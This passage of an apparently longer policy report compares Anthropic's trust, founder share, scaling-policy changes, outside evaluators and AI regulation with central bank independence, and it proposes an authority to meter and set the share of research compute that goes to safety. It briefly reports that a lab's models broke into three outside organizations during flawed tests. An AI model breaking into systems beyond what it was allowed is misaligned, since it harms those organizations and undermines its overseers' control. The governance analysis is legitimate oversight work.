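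General judgment might be enough if the trustees made the decision themselves. In the earlier illustration, a delegate who feels no temptation can carry out the original plan of 40% without putting extra weight on safety. But the trustees act only through other people. If they have a quarter of the influence over the decision and give safety the same weight as the plan does, the safety share rises from management's preferred 30% to only 32.5%. To bring it to 40%, they would need to give safety a weight of 4. Members' concern for safety therefore matters more when an authority has less direct control over the decision.

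Eminent generalists do have an advantage if the trust ever clashes with investors. OpenAI's directors lost partly because few influential people defended them, and investors would find it harder to dismiss Bernanke, a former Fed chair, as naive about markets. But he would be working without a clear goal like the 2% inflation target the Fed adopted while he was in charge. The trustees are instructed to make sure that Anthropic balances its purposes responsibly, which is too vague for outsiders to tell whether they are succeeding.

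### The founder share

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company and existing holders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised at a record $81.3 billion. The first trade, at $111.50, valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of stock. The table combines that description with details from Lichtenberg.

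| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven cofounders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | None |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
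| E | Employees other than the cofounders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If they have no majority, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anthropic also warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt them financially, even in the long term.

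The Class F share protects the mission from investors, but it does not separate the authority from management. The seven founders include the people who run the research and the computing power behind it: the chief executive, the president, the chief science officer and the chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Even after giving away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged, they would each have about $4 billion.

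Anthropic has also committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and about $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, so it needs to keep growing quickly to meet these commitments. This adds to the temptation to put research compute into models that customers will pay for, whatever the founders think about safety.

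However, the founders may care more about safety than the investors who would otherwise control these votes. They left OpenAI in 2020 and built Anthropic around safety. An investor who wanted Anthropic to abandon safety research could not outvote them. On this view, the founders resemble a conservative central banker, except that they also stand to gain from favoring capabilities over safety.

The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days. The directors will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile buyer as the Fed's staggered terms slow a president. The trust has no expiry date and would gain power once the founders' votes were gone. But if crunch time comes within the next few years, the founders will probably still be in the group.

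### Who can end the trust

In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It described this as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. The required majority would increase as the trust gained power, because the company expected that fewer corrections would be needed and the stakes would be higher. Reports later put the threshold at 85%.

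This provision is hard to find in the charter. According to loops, the charter in force in early October 2026 gave other shareholders no way to override the trust and let the Class T stock become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. The power to end the trust must therefore lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. KSL reports that the prospectus also provides for the Class T stock to disappear or pass to someone not bound by the mission. Directors would then still have to follow the company's public-purpose provisions.

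If an 85% threshold still applied and covered all votes, the Class F share would give the founders a veto over ending the trust. They would have about 61% of the votes, with 50.1% from that share and about 11% from their ordinary shares. To end the trust, they would need another 24 points, or roughly three fifths of everyone else's votes. All the other shareholders together would have only 39%, so investors would lose their power to end the trust or remove its trustees unless the founders joined them.

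Some commentators read the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Anthropic confirms on the prospectus's cover only that the employees' Class E stock votes on "certain limited matters", which it doesn't name there. Popular AI says these votes concern "specified protections". That fits the commentators' reading, but it would also fit a rule letting employees block changes that weaken the trust.

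If the reading is right, the founders would need the employees' agreement, which is a better safeguard than letting the founders decide alone. Giordani and Spagnolo similarly argued that central banks are harder to undermine when two chambers have to agree. The same commentators say that employees will get these votes mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Those with the most votes would then have given up some of their financial stake in the outcome. But OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board within days, and Anthropic's might do the same.

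Fried thinks that a power to remove the trustees makes Anthropic's arrangement workable, because investors will supply money more readily if the trustees can be removed, and trustees who know this will avoid reckless decisions.

Shareholders will most want to remove the trustees when the trustees are most useful. An 85% threshold is an obstacle while investors disagree about the company's direction, but at crunch time capabilities work may be so profitable that nearly all of them agree, which would make the threshold easy to meet. A required delay would address this problem better than a higher threshold. If removal took effect a year after the vote, shareholders could still end a failed experiment, but they could not remove the trustees in time to win a race that lasts months.

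### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says that employees told a longtime critic more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer toward the sirens.

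Under Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever it lacks adequate safeguards. It would continue development if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the old commitments, it publishes plans for improving safety and reports on the risks of its models.

This could be time inconsistency. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it made the pledge and about $380 billion in the month it dropped the pledge, so a pause had become far more expensive. The company had also already used the policy to attract staff and persuade other developers to adopt similar ones. But Anthropic could reply that it had learned since 2023 that its rivals would not stop. In Gan's race model, one developer's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If Anthropic's rivals were close behind, a pause might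 have cost it a great deal and protected the public less than it had hoped.

Both explanations are plausible, so it matters who decided. An independent authority could have asked for evidence that the facts had changed and rejected the new policy if they had not. Under the 2024 rules, the board had to consult the trustees but could adopt the policy without their approval. Directors chosen by the trust did not become a majority until April. There is no public sign that the trustees objected or obtained any changes.

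Someone also has to judge whether the new condition is met. A lead over competitors is hard to measure, and management has an interest in finding it too small to justify a pause. The trustees could make this judgment without running the company, if the policy gave them the authority.

### The pause in the summer of 2026

Anthropic did pause some training a few months later. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly. On August 31 it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused its use of higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which models practice tasks) for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

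No public account describes the trust taking part in these decisions. The trustees may have advised the company privately, as it expects them to do on matters of risk. But the trust's fourth board seat was vacant throughout the pause, so the directors the trust had chosen could not have outvoted the others if management had refused to act.

The pause shows that Anthropic's management will give up some capabilities work after an incident, as OpenAI's did in the same months. It is weaker evidence about safety's share of compute. Stopping risky training frees compute, but the company did not say whether alignment researchers got any of it. Moving the 150 engineers, about 3% of Anthropic's staff, had no direct effect on research compute because they came from product teams. Security and reliability work also helps sell a product, so management had commercial reasons for the transfer.

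On the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised more broadly that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe and under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He also wanted Anthropic to direct more of its talent toward checking that its systems are safe.

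Amodei gave no figure for that shift and did not say who would judge whether confidence was justified. If the trustees thought management was moving too fast, they could tell the board. If the board disagreed, the trustees would have to replace directors, and the new directors would have to persuade Amodei or dismiss him.

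## Outside auditors, evaluators and regulators

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust both belong to the companies they oversee, and neither decides how those companies divide their research compute. An outside body would not owe its existence to management, but it would need management's cooperation or legal authority to see inside the company. One proposal between these two approaches would keep safety staff inside the company and protect them as if they worked for an independent government agency.

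### Independent agencies as a model

In the Lawfare article *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) suggested giving AI companies' safety teams some of the protections that the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission have. The failed dismissal of Sam Altman had convinced him that a board cannot oversee safety alone, especially if the people who inform it answer to the chief executive.

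He used OpenAI as his example. Its Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided which cases to pass on to management and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. They rotated every year, and OpenAI's framework did not protect them from dismissal. If the team found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

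Caputo wanted the board to ratify appointments and the members to have protection from removal. The members would report directly to the board and be funded from a reserve that did not depend on the company's growth, so that opposing the chief executive would not threaten their livelihoods. He accepted that this would slow decisions and cost money, and he thought governments would still have to regulate the companies from outside.

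Each of these features would need changes before it could protect the safety share. Ratification lets the board reject a bad candidate, but management could keep proposing people who agree with it until the board accepts one. Protection from dismissal would not have saved the Superalignment team, because OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members. A charter would have to protect the body and its powers as well as its members, and someone would have to enforce it. Lisa Cook kept her seat at the Fed because of a court order, but American courts rarely force a private company to take an employee back.

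Reserving money for safety research has a similar weakness. Safety researchers need to run experiments on the company's newest models, and moving those models to a rented data center would create a security risk, so the researchers would need a reserved share of the company's own chips.

Caputo's proposal differs most from the Fed in its mandate. The Fed sets interest rates itself, but Caputo's protected staff would assess risks and make recommendations, and management would still decide unless the board intervened. In the model of Eijffinger and Hoeberichts, a central bank's extra concern about inflation has no effect if the bank has no say in policy. Similarly, a safety team's extra concern about safety would have no effect if the team could only advise on compute, however well protected it was.

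### Evaluators with access like an employee's

In his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

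Anthropic began in October with METR, the nonprofit where Ajeya Cotra works. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. If METR thinks a removal is unjustified, it can say so publicly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

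Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. A middle tier of evaluators will see more than SecureBio does and can publish without permission.

METR's right to publish fixes one defect of the Superalignment arrangement, in which people who saw the compute shortage risked losing their equity if they spoke about it after leaving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company. However, publication is METR's only sanction. When a bank examiner finds a serious problem, her regulator can order the bank to fix it. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily, and no law would stop it from ending the arrangement.

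The access may also be narrower than the phrase "employee-like" suggests. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that the companies are doing useful things but have not delivered everything they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

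Anthropic lists compute among the commercially sensitive subjects it can't discuss fully in public, and gives this as a reason for letting evaluators see more than the public does. METR might be able to check the company's estimate of the share of its research compute that goes to safety. METR's stated task is to assess risks, incidents and safety practices, and it could reasonably count that share as a safety practice. It could report that the share was too low but could not raise the share itself.

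### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed. The one-page accord is voluntary. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

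In the accord text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so if it planned to spend 1% of its research compute on safety and did so, its auditor could truthfully report that everything was operating as intended. The board committee has a wider task, since it must ensure that the company fixes any problems. But the text does not mention research compute, and it leaves the company to decide what powers the committee has.

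Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the agreement does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might reduce this problem. They also acknowledged that governments might eventually turn the agreed steps into law.

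### State and European law

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. California's registry of auditors is a response to a different problem, that anyone can claim to audit AI. It helps the public find out who does this work, but it gives listed auditors no right to enter a company or inspect its research.

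Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Anthropic backed the state's bill, SB 315, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A compulsory audit is harder to cancel than a voluntary one. But if crunch time lasts 18 months, a developer might go through only one or two audits during it, or crunch time could end before the first required audit. An auditor would also have no basis for calling safety's share of compute too low unless the law or the developer's own framework specifies a share.

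A company can also treat its legal paperwork as separate from its real plans. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He suspects that a company that wanted to could easily game any required risk report.

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any of these bodies. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

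The fine would matter little to a company growing as fast as Anthropic, and losing the European market would hurt it far more. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to figures thezvi quotes in his review of its prospectus, so the largest possible fine in 2026 would be about $138 million. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was taking in more than $180 million a day.

Even the European Commission has little power over the share of research compute that goes to safety. The AI Act makes developers document the computing power they used to train a model, but not how they divided the rest of their research compute. The Act also exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. A recall, like a release veto, has no effect on a model that a developer keeps for its own researchers.

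In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the US federal government a month of access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

| Outside body | Legal basis | What it can see | What it can do about a problem | Control over the safety share |
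|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Voluntary commitment | Much of what the company's own risk assessors see | Publish its findings | None |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Voluntary commitment | Employee-like access, as promised | Report what they find | None |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary accord | Whatever is needed to test the company's controls | Report to a committee of the board | None |
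| Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | State law | Whatever the annual audit covers | Report failures to meet the standard | None, unless the standard includes one |
| European Commission | EU AI Act | Documents and the model itself | Fine the developer, or restrict or recall the model | None directly |

### Binding every developer at once

A safety-weighted authority at one company leaves its rivals free to speed up, whereas an outside body could bind all of them. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked for something similar in a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that urges Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories say "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape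 the petition's wording.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a plan under which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and resume only when they meet safety thresholds. In the weakest version, public pressure enforces the pause. In another, developers sign an agreement to pause. In a third, a single auditor evaluates every developer's models, and all the developers stop if one fails. In the last, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The single auditor comes closest to a shared authority, though it would decide when research stops rather than how much compute goes to safety.

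Amodei's September essay proposed two further steps after embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would first agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He said some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support, which fits Cotra's worry about antitrust law. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

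Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but according to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, it would pace its research only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that it expects to lose to competitors if it does not "close the loop", meaning have its AI build better AI. Because it describes automated research as essential to its business, it has strong reasons both to want a common rule and not to slow down before one exists.

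Anthropic moved slightly beyond this position on November 30, when it announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new frontier models. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and over 100 more were to follow, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. The delay is therefore better evidence of restraint than the pauses that followed the summer's break-ins, although Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that the company calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

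On the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for the most advanced developers. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. The law would also make embedded evaluators compulsory. These powers would apply inside the company, where the accord and the Commission can do little.

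The most original part is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could use a significantly more capable model for safety work but not to advance its next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If a developer trained a much better model every 180 days, safety researchers would have first use of the best model half the time with a 90-day wait, and about 8% of the time with a 14-day wait. The waiting period partly answers the argument that safety research has to wait for more capable models.

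A waiting period still leaves management free to divide the compute as it likes. Capabilities researchers could keep using the previous model on 90% of the chips while only safety researchers had access to the new one. Amodei also rejects limits on compute and prefers capability thresholds. If a company's model passed a threshold without corresponding progress in safety, the company could not train or deploy it. This could indirectly raise the safety share, because management would need results from safety researchers before it could continue, as OpenAI did in August. But a regulator can measure capabilities much more easily than progress in safety, and Amodei has not proposed any specific thresholds.

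The executives who endorsed pacing may mean different things by it. Outlook India reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would leave the pace of internal research, and the compute used for it, unchanged.

### China, capture and competence

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Trump has used the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times also criticized the plan, calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

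Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a long pause by American companies alone could use it up. A modest rule would use up much less of it. If a 90-day wait set a developer back by 30 days, because its researchers could still use older models, and the developer trained two such models a year, it would lose two months a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would last three years even if nothing else changed. Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, which could lengthen the lead. Thezvi thinks the lead is already larger than Amodei says. If China did accept a common rule, someone would still have to verify compliance, which Amodei acknowledges is hard.

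Others worry more about the regulator than about the race. Brivael Le Pogam, cofounder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei has thought a great deal about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his objection that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut newcomers out. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small firms would escape most of its costs. But an ambitious newcomer would become subject to the law just as it became a serious competitor.

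Capture by politicians may be the greater danger in the United States. A president who thinks winning the AI race matters most could appoint people who agree. The leaders of a new federal AI agency would probably lack the Fed's protection from dismissal, just as the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission, one of Caputo's two models, now lack it. A legislature could limit the damage by passing a law that sets a minimum safety share, lets the authority raise it but not lower it, and requires the same share of every developer. Officials who captured the authority could then keep it from going above the minimum, but they could not abolish the minimum or single out one company.

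Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself and why anyone should trust the chief executive of the company winning the race to set the pace of AI. These questions are a serious problem for a voluntary agreement among developers but have much less force against a law, because elected legislators would choose the goal and could change it. Legislators would still have to meet Tucker's condition that outsiders can tell whether the agency is succeeding. Outsiders could easily check this against a required safety share, but the share measures effort rather than safety.

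Legislation may come too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. In his September essay, he accepts that laws take time and asks companies to develop voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Delegation helps because legislators have to act only once. An agency that could extend a waiting period or raise safety's share of compute would not need a new law each time the technology changed.

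An independent authority would need staff who understand the research, and Cotra thinks few such regulators exist yet. AI companies employ many of the people who could do the work and can pay them far more, though METR, an outside organization, has attracted some of them. A single authority overseeing all the companies would use these people more efficiently than a separate body at each, because staff who had learned to recognize disguised capabilities work at one developer could look for it at the others.

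### What an authority over compute would need

None of these proposals gives an outside body control over the share of compute that goes to safety. The requirements below are this report's own inference from the record of central banks, OpenAI and Anthropic. They would apply whether the authority covered one developer or all of them.

**Metered records of research jobs.** The software that assigns jobs to chips can record how many chips each job used and for how long, along with the team, the model and the stated purpose. The authority should get these records automatically instead of relying on managers' summaries. It could check the total against bills from cloud providers, so that a developer could not hide a whole cluster. The same software could enforce the split by refusing to start new capabilities jobs once capabilities research had used up its share. OpenAI's Control Room already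 checks whether each agent's job has permission to run, so such a control seems feasible.

The authority, rather than the developer, should define safety work and publish its rulings on difficult cases, as tax authorities do. It would have to rule early on whether monitoring counts. If the definition changes, the authority should publish safety's share of research compute under both the old and new definitions for a while.

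Krell's objection to METR's six evaluators is less damaging for this authority, because estimating a share takes fewer people than finding every danger. If the authority reads a random sample of 200 jobs labeled as safety work and finds that 10% are really capabilities work, the true figure is probably between 6% and 14%. At half an hour a job, three people could do this in a week. Since a few very large jobs may use much of the compute, they should read all of those and sample the rest. The staff must be able to understand an experiment from its code and plan. They should own no shares in any developer and should wait some time after leaving before they work for one.

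The authority could receive records weekly, set the compute split monthly, and be able to act within days of an incident. In the last three months of Gan's main scenario, it would make about three regular decisions instead of one. It should announce in advance what split will apply if it fails to decide in time, because management could otherwise gain by delaying.

The authority would need a budget that it does not negotiate with the developer. A levy set at a fixed percentage of spending on research compute would grow with the activity the authority oversees. At 0.5%, Anthropic's estimated $4.1 billion of research compute in 2025 would have yielded about $20 million, enough for 40 people at $500,000 each. The authority would also need compute on the developer's systems so that it could repeat experiments whose results it doubted.

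Someone has to be able to override the authority when it makes a bad decision. For an authority inside one company, this could be the board, and for one shared between companies, a government minister answerable to the legislature. Whoever uses the override should have to publish the order and the reasons on the first day, and the order should take effect only after a delay of perhaps a month. Similarly, New Zealand's 1989 central bank law let the government set aside the price stability goal only by a public order that expired. Management or ministers might still try to pressure the authority in private, as Nixon did with the chair of the Fed, so the authority should also publish a record of its contacts with them.
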